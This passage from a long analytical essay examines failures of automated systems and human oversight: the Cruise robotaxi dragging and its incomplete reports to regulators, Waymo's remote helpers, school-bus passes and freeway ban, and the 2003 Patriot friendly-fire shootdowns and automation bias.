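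Pulling over reduces the chance that other traffic will hit the car, but it endangers anyone touching the car or trapped beneath it. The collision software was supposed to account for this by responding differently to different impacts. But it depended on locating people, and a collision can throw them where the sensors cannot detect them. A fallback that moves the car therefore requires much more information than one that keeps it stationary, at a time when the car's information is likely to be poor.

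### Staying put or clearing the road

There are serious reasons to clear the road after a collision, since another vehicle may run into a stationary car and a blocked lane can delay an ambulance. Cruise designed its response to collisions to minimise both safety risks and "other disruption". San Francisco officials were also putting pressure on the company because its cars had stalled in traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move promptly after a collision, although the investigations do not establish that.

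The case for staying put is that moving can do much more harm than waiting. The earlier rule for weighing wrong and missed actions applies here, with waiting as the action. If dragging a person is 999 times as bad as blocking a city lane for half a minute, the car should wait whenever the chance that someone is under or against it exceeds 1 in 1,000. The chance is far higher than that after the car has hit an unidentified object and lost track of a pedestrian. On a dark motorway, where the next lorry might arrive at full speed, waiting could be a third as bad as dragging someone. The threshold would then be 1 in 4, and a car with little reason to suspect that anyone was under or against it should move.

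Clearing the road therefore makes sense after a minor collision with another vehicle, if the car can account for everyone nearby and traffic is approaching fast. It also makes sense on a railway crossing, where staying could be fatal. A car that has hit something that might be a person should normally stay still until someone has checked. Koopman goes further, arguing that a car should not move after a collision unless it knows the position of every pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone underneath. He thinks a brief wait for remote staff is justified even if the public dislikes the delay. His rule seems right for a city street, but he does not estimate how often a stopped car causes another crash, and on a motorway the rule might cause deaths.

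Cruise changed its collision software and reported that the new version would have kept the car still on 2 October. The recall covered 950 units, all with the same defect. The day after the crash, safety and engineering staff had asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify grounding it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event. The fleet's overall record was relevant, but Cruise did not yet know how often the error could recur. Cruise took about three weeks to search its driving data and run simulations, while its driverless cars stayed on the road.

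### What Cruise told regulators

The robotaxi's full video showed 45 seconds from nine cameras, and its sensor data let Exponent time many events to a hundredth of a second. But the car automatically sent staff shorter clips first, and these ended before the dragging. Cruise's managers spent the night using a 14-second clip to rebut news reports that had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. The company's communications team drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

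At 3:45 am, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise briefed officials later that day. Senior managers decided not to correct the company's public account, and staff kept giving reporters the false statement into the afternoon. The dragging became public on 6 October, when Forbes reported that a local politician had described it.

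Cruise planned to show the full video at its briefings and wait for questions. Before a call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, one of the company's lawyers described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". But problems with an employee's internet connection stopped the video before it reached that part, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the movement. When the video played properly for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, they noticed the movement and asked about it.

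The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, disputes that Cruise showed it the full video. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended at the first stop and that the department learned of the later movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played the full video, or tried to, but a forensic check of the computer was inconclusive and the firm interviewed only people from Cruise's side. In any case, nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel heard second-hand that one employee had said "we dodged a bullet" afterwards.

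The written reports were worse, because a bad connection could not explain what they left out. Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash within a day, update the report on the tenth day, and describe what happened before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 records that both reports left out the dragging. Cruise had made a paralegal mainly responsible for the reports. He did not know about the dragging when he filed the first one, but a deputy general counsel who did know had approved the draft. Cruise first included the dragging in a report on 3 November, ten days after the DMV suspended the company.

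Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before filing its first report, which suggests it was not trying to keep the dragging secret. Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. The DMV did not receive the full video until 13 October. If Cruise had explained the dragging at its first meeting with the DMV, the department could have considered a suspension ten days earlier.

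When a driverless car crashes, investigators are especially dependent on the company, because it holds the car's data and may be the only one who can explain what the car did. Even a complete record is of little use to a regulator who sees only part of it or doesn't know which seconds to watch. Newer British and European laws also require companies to disclose safety information.

### Penalties and the end of the service

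On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing. In its order for the commercial permit, the DMV said it was acting because the cars were not safe for public use and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise stopped driverless operations in its other cities two days later.

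Under the consent order, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report regularly for two years on its operations, software updates and traffic violations. In November 2024 it also settled a criminal charge, admitting that it gave NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors could revive the case if it broke the agreement within three years.

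Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise's formal admission carries more weight than the conclusion of a law firm it had hired, even though a company may accept a settlement partly to avoid a trial.

Prosecutors in the Tempe case charged the operator but not the company. The Cruise car had no operator to charge, and the company paid two federal penalties. Both were for inaccurate reports, not for designing a car that could move off with someone underneath. The recall and the DMV's suspension addressed the design.

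Eleven employees with some involvement in the briefings left Cruise, Vogt resigned, and the company cut its workforce by 24%. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Koopman had argued earlier that year that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, had forced Cruise to halt its service. The DMV's order only partly supports him, because the DMV also based it on the car's behaviour. Full disclosure on 3 October might have preserved more of the regulators' trust, but it might also have led them to suspend the service sooner.

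## Waymo in 2025 and 2026: cars that ask people for help

Cruise's robotaxi drove off before any of its remote staff had looked at the scene. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, designs its cars to ask a person about some uncertain situations before acting. By February 2026 it had about 3,000 cars giving more than 400,000 rides a week in American cities, which makes it a good test of whether remote staff can improve a machine's decisions. During a power cut in December 2025, the cars sent more requests for help than the staff could answer in time. Three weeks later in Austin, a remote helper gave a car the wrong answer.

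### How a car asks for help

The car's software requests help when it meets something ambiguous, such as traffic cones that could be closing either of two lanes. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo said that a car may also request help as an extra check when it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available helper whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question. Nobody watches a particular car between requests, and helpers return to a common pool after answering.

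According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the helper sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The simplest requests are for a fact, such as which lane the cones close. For harder ones, the helper can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path around an obstacle.

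The software controls the steering and brakes throughout. It keeps assessing the scene while it waits for a helper, and it resolves the vast majority of its questions before one replies. It can also reject or delay a suggestion. In one example Waymo published, a car held back from a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The closest Waymo comes to remote driving is a tool that lets a specially trained helper move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Tesla's helpers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

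Waymo describes this help as advice. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even if the car remains "in charge". This seems right whenever the software acts on an answer it could not work out itself, because the helper has then made the decision and the car may have no good grounds for rejecting the answer.

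Waymo told Markey that helpers answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average. Most of that time is a person looking and thinking, since a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. The arrangement suits a car that can stop and wait for an answer, and Waymo does not expect helpers to prevent collisions.

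After a crash, an alert should reach staff in about a tenth of a second, but Waymo designs the car to pull over even if no one has confirmed the collision. This sounds uncomfortably like the design that failed at Cruise, and the letter doesn't explain how the car would first check for someone underneath.

### Seventy helpers for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers are on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. The team that handles collisions and talks to the police is entirely American. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, which is about 340 miles of driving per hour for each helper on duty.

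Whether 70 helpers are enough depends on how often the cars ask and how long each answer takes. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen but treats the rate as a trade secret. Markey wrote to seven companies, and his office found that none would disclose how often helpers intervene. He then asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

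Waymo objects that a raw count of requests is of little use for judging its software, because the cars resolve many of them without help. Waymo may be right, but a city still needs the count to judge whether the service could cope with an emergency. In 2025, an outside audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's remote assistance followed the industry's recommended practice. The audit assessed training and daily operations, but a normal day is a poor guide to what happens when thousands of cars meet the same problem.

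### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes asked a human helper to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, acknowledged a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which created a backlog. The late answers added to the existing congestion.

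Videos showed cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some were blocking other Waymo cars. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, halted the service and resumed it a day later. In its account, Waymo doesn't say how many cars got stuck or for how long.

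Seventy people can serve 3,000 cars only because the cars usually run into trouble at different times. During the blackout, many of them ran into the same problem within a few hours. One car waiting at a junction for a minute does little harm, but a few dozen can block a street for everyone, including ambulances.

An invented example shows how the waiting grows. Suppose that 20 helpers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they can answer 40 a minute. Requests normally arrive at 30 a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. A blackout then raises the rate to 50 a minute for half an hour. After *t* minutes of this,

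requests waiting = (50 − 40) × *t*,

and a new request has to wait for that number divided by 40.

| Minutes since the lights failed | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Almost none |
| 10 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 30 (rate returns to normal) | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 45 | 150 | 3.75 minutes |
| 60 | 0 | Almost none |

Requests exceed capacity by only a quarter, but helpers' response times rise from seconds to minutes. The backlog lasts for half an hour after the request rate returns to normal, because the staff can clear only 10 extra requests a minute.

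Delays could easily be worse if traffic jams make the scenes harder to read and each answer takes 40 seconds. The same 20 people could then answer only 30 requests a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests would be waiting and a new one would wait 20 minutes. The backlog would never clear, even if requests fell back to their usual rate of 30 a minute, because the helpers could only keep up with the new ones. Smith suspects that poor management of the queue can also make delays keep growing. For example, a helper might answer a car that is boxed in by another Waymo car whose own request is still waiting.

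In the original example, the backlog would stop growing if there were six more helpers or if the cars asked a quarter fewer questions. Waymo chose to have its cars ask less. It began giving them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and explained that the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment, when it was especially cautious. It also promised to improve its emergency planning, but did not mention hiring more helpers.

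Letting the cars decide more for themselves is reasonable if helpers nearly always confirmed what the software already planned to do, since a check that comes seven minutes late and changes nothing is worse than no check. But if helpers often corrected the software, the update removed a safeguard when the roads were most confusing. Waymo must know from its logs how often helpers made corrections, and that figure would be more useful to a regulator than the 7,000 successful crossings.

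Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures. Koopman wanted proof that the company could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might also cut off the mobile network, and then no number of remote helpers would be enough. California has since adopted standards for remote staff and now requires driverless cars to leave or stay out of zones that officials close in an emergency, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

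The blackout also raises the question of whether Waymo's cars belong at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, where the company places them. A Level 4 car does all the driving within set areas and can reach a safe stop without a person's help. Smith says a car that waits for help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop, arguably belongs at Level 3, which relies on a person being ready to take over.

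### Passing school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers who approach a bus showing these signals must stop and stay stopped.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street, halted, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side. It passed close to children getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By late November, the school district in Austin had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars. In one, the car drove past "while the student was still in the road", according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

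In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and drove the car on to make room. Nobody had made sure that the duty to stay stopped would override the feature.

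Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall followed on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles and required no further updates.

Five of the 19 passes in Austin came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about its updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not have received the new software yet, which weakens the evidence that the updates failed. But by late January the district had counted 23 passes, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the December recall.

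On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential, and opening a review is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), so later changes may have worked. But citations are an imperfect measure because someone has to catch the violation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports in Atlanta depended on people who happened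 to be watching.

The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that, up to early 2026, the cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around school buses.

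Even if Koopman's estimate is several times too high, the refusal is hard to defend. Waymo knew of a defect that could kill a child, and it could have avoided the danger by suspending service for a few hours on school days in part of one city. Koopman adds that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus tracking to keep away from the buses. With either measure, Waymo would not have had to rely on the software for a decision it was known to get wrong.

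### The wrong answer

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what followed. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a helper in Novi, Michigan. Another vehicle went by before the helper answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash.

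The decision was not urgent. The car had correctly stopped and could have waited until the bus folded away its stop arms, which would have briefly delayed the traffic behind. Instead, the human check led the car to break the law.

A second opinion reduces this kind of error only if the car needs both opinions to agree before it moves. Suppose the software and the helper each miss one active bus signal in 100, independently of each other. A car that moves only when both agree would wrongly pass one bus in 10,000, while a car that always follows the helper's answer would wrongly pass one in 100, however good its software is. The car in Austin apparently treated the helper's answer as decisive. Markey's office cites the case as a reason to doubt the industry's assurances that cars will ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is fair and applies beyond this incident, because a car that requests help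 when its software is uncertain is poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer.

Markey's office also asks whether the helper had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the video. Half of Waymo's helpers need only a Philippine licence, which is a legitimate concern, but this one was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second is also an unlikely explanation, because the signals were already on when the car stopped. The helper may have had a poor view, misread the question or hurried. Waymo assesses its helpers on how quickly they handle requests as well as on correctness, which could encourage them to rush.

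The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Its account is preliminary, and Bot Mutiny reported in November 2026 that the investigation was still open. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would come out in early 2027 at the earliest.

Waymo's general policy is to decertify a helper immediately after a mistake and require retraining. That may well prevent the same person from repeating the error. But it focuses on the individual, much as the prosecution in Tempe did. Another helper who misreads a bus could still send a car past it unless Waymo also changes how the software uses helpers' answers.

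### One error in every car

The August software release put the same error in handling school buses into 3,067 cars, and the error appeared in Atlanta and Austin within weeks. This was a common-cause failure, which can also affect separately written programs.

The helper's wrong answer affected one car on one morning. Remote helpers are valuable partly because 70 people are unlikely to all misread the same bus. They are more likely to make the same mistake if they share a misleading camera view or a badly worded question, but they still vary more than 3,067 copies of one program.

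Shared software also makes errors unusually quick to fix. Waymo owned every affected car and could identify which software each was running, so it didn't have to notify owners. The update reached the whole fleet in 12 days. Finding the error and preparing the update took longer. Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, eight weeks before the last car received the fix, and the cars kept driving during school hours throughout that time.

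A recall can fix only the problems that engineers have understood. The November update stopped the software from prioritising courtesy to the bus over staying stopped, but it could not prevent a helper from answering "No". Each release can also introduce new errors. Koopman reasons that if the passes began only in autumn 2025, different software drove the millions of safe miles before then, so those miles were a poor guide to how the new version would behave around a school bus. Waymo confirms in its recall report that the behaviour began with the August release.

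### The safety record

None of this shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. Waymo says that its cars, over their driverless miles, have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In its letter to Markey, the company reported 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over the first 127 million driverless miles.

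These are Waymo's own figures, and it had to choose which human drivers and roads to count. But the difference in injury crashes would disappear only if Waymo had overstated the human crash rate more than fivefold, which seems unlikely. The evidence on deaths is weaker. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, roughly one for every 80 million miles driven. At that rate, 127 million miles would produce only one or two deaths, so a difference of one could easily be chance.

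Koopman's point about changing software applies here too, because Waymo kept releasing new software as its cars covered those miles. Crash figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that ends without a collision. The recall report recorded no collisions caused by the school-bus defect, so those passes would not count against Waymo in the comparison.

A reader of Koopman's article asked whether it is worth accepting cars that are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations. If the only alternative were to reject them, the answer would probably be yes. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles also passed the bus, so replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers would not have made it safe to cross. But Austin had asked only for a pause at certain hours, which would have kept most of the benefit.

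In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and was crossing quickly between it and a large SUV stopped in front. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25. It braked but struck her with the front right of the car. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

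The car's speed before it braked probably mattered a lot. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so at the legal limit the car would have needed more than twice the distance to stop. But a careful driver might have gone slower still, because the crash happened outside a school at 8:30 in the morning, only about 12 metres beyond a 15 mph zone. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and one case isn't enough to show whether a human driver would have done better.

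The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A helper in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb further up the street. The girl was already on the pavement, so a person had time to take part in the decision to move. Cruise's software had made the same kind of decision alone in a twentieth of a second.

### California's freeway bar

Asking for help is harder on a freeway. At 65 mph, a car travels 290 metres in the 10 seconds a helper might take to answer. Stopping there to wait is also much more dangerous than on a city street. The software therefore has to recognise a closed lane or a police signal by itself.

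In 2026, some of Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The company paused its freeway rides in May, filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen such cases, and resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. Waymo says that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that there was no collision.

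On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reports. The restriction applies to both the commercial and the driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

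Under the ban, Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. The ban is much narrower than the suspension of Cruise in 2023. The DMV withdrew permission only for the kind of road where it had evidence of repeated failure, after earlier corrections had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Koopman had proposed a similar points system after the cars passed school buses, under which repeated violations would make a company stop operating in the relevant conditions. He saw no such consequence from state regulators in the school-bus cases.

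Before it lifts the freeway ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Days after the ban, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where people direct traffic by hand, according to Sinkewicz (2026), *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, but The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871. The DMV has not set a date for letting Waymo back on freeways, and at the end of November the company was still working on the fix for closed lanes.

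## The Patriot missile system, 2003, and the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles to destroy them. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Unlike a Waymo car, which can stop and wait for an answer when it is unsure about a school bus, a Patriot crew that waits to identify an incoming missile may be killed by it.

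Both shootdowns happened even though people in the chain of command had the power to prevent the launch. This shows that such a power can fail as a safeguard when time is short and the machine is usually right.

### How Patriot decides

Two operators in a van control the battery's radar and launchers. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it gives permission to fire. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and classifies it by how it flies. The battery also sends a coded radio signal, called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If the object flies like a missile and doesn't answer, the operators' screen shows a missile symbol.

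The crew selects one of two modes, which determines what happens next. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes both in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, an arrangement called a human veto. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation. The operators can also abort a missile in flight.

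Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. Early studies by Hawley and others suggested that its software was too "brittle" for these conditions, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

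The Army had its Patriot crews switch to automatic operation against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to direct each step. The Army was very pleased with the results, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In the following years, the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews.

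### The Tornado

At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew fired in self-defence. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet (5,500 metres) and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

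The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributory factors. One was that Patriot's programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

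The Tornado's IFF equipment was also faulty. It had passed a check on the ground, but the investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. They suspected a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. A complete power failure would presumably have prevented a reply to that code too.

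The battery was also unusually isolated because its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. It reached headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a better view of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the aircraft as friendly.

The software classified the track as hostile partly because there was no IFF reply, and the crew relied on the same signal to check that classification. One broken device therefore disabled two checks that looked separate, which makes this a small common-cause failure.

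The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. They may have measured from different moments. The British figure deserves more weight because it comes from an inquiry with access to the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing. Even a minute is short for two people who believe a missile is coming at them and cannot easily contact anyone else.

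The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if it had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The British summary describes the crew launching the missile, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, calls Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". If the crew did give the order, requiring their approval protected the Tornado no better than letting them veto an automatic launch would have.

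### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, the Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot under pressure.

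The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that searches for its target with its own seeker during the final approach. It found no ballistic missile and instead hit an F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain they had hit an aircraft. Other accounts, including Hawley's earlier one, describe the F/A-18 itself as misclassified. His later explanation is more detailed and better explains how a jet could be mistaken for a ballistic missile.

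The commanders' precaution was sensible in principle. Patriot could no longer fire until a person acted, so the human role became closer to approving launches than vetoing them. But the action that approved a launch was also the normal way to prepare for one. A separate "fire" command, or a clear warning that the batteries would shoot as soon as they were ready, might have saved White.

The crews had seen false tracks before. A 2004 report reproduced in the AI Incident Database quotes a CBS account of operators seeing "spurious targets" that the system identified as incoming ballistic missiles. Two days after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot learned that a radar had targeted him, assumed it was Iraqi, and fired on what was a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board counted this as the war's third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot.

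### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, and the coalition deployed about 60 American and allied Patriot batteries. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to a very low rate of one for every 20,500 sorties, but they made up 18% of the American engagements. Real targets were rare. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged, so even a tiny chance of misjudging a friendly aircraft produced a substantial share of the launches.

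The engagements look different when separated by what the software reported:

| Reported target | Engagements | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Anti-radiation missile | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One case is far too few to give an error rate for anti-radiation alarms, but together with the broad criteria, it suggests that crews should have been more suspicious of these alarms than of the other kind. If a wrong shot and a missed missile were equally bad, the earlier rule for weighing errors would favour firing whenever the chance of a real missile exceeded one half. The other kind of alarm, at nine in ten, easily passes that test. The anti-radiation alarm that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew may well have failed it, but the Army had taught operators to trust both kinds.

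### Automation bias

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how his branch had reached this point. He was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked how anyone could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who took on the study, found that the Patriot crews' problems went well beyond keeping their attention, a difficulty similar to the one Uber's operator faced in Tempe.

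Hawley and his colleagues read documents from the official investigations, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train. They concluded that the crews had been prone to automation bias, which is unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. A person with this bias monitors the machine less carefully and tends to do whatever it recommends. An operator can therefore be awake and watching the screen without independently checking the machine's output.

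The study traced the bias to decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in software upgrades, and neither the operators' training nor their written procedures mentioned it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's errors, but no test checked whether they could. Users continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

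Training made the problem worse. Official investigators criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and units judged a crew's readiness by how well it performed those drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" to entrust to crews with such limited training.

Hawley is not a neutral observer, because he had warned against relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns proved him right. His study also reconstructs events afterwards, so it cannot measure how much the bias changed what the crews did. The Tornado shootdown can be explained more simply, at least in part, by how little information the crew had besides the machine's output. Even a sceptical operator might have fired at an unidentified object that seemed to be diving at the battery.

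But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised crews' training and the trust it encouraged. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been fully trained, but their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The explanations are compatible, because a crew that knew about the classification errors would have had a reason to use the remaining seconds to ask the neighbouring battery what it could see.

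### A veto on paper

American rules had required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot for about 20 years before Hawley wrote *Patriot Wars*, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials were satisfied if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

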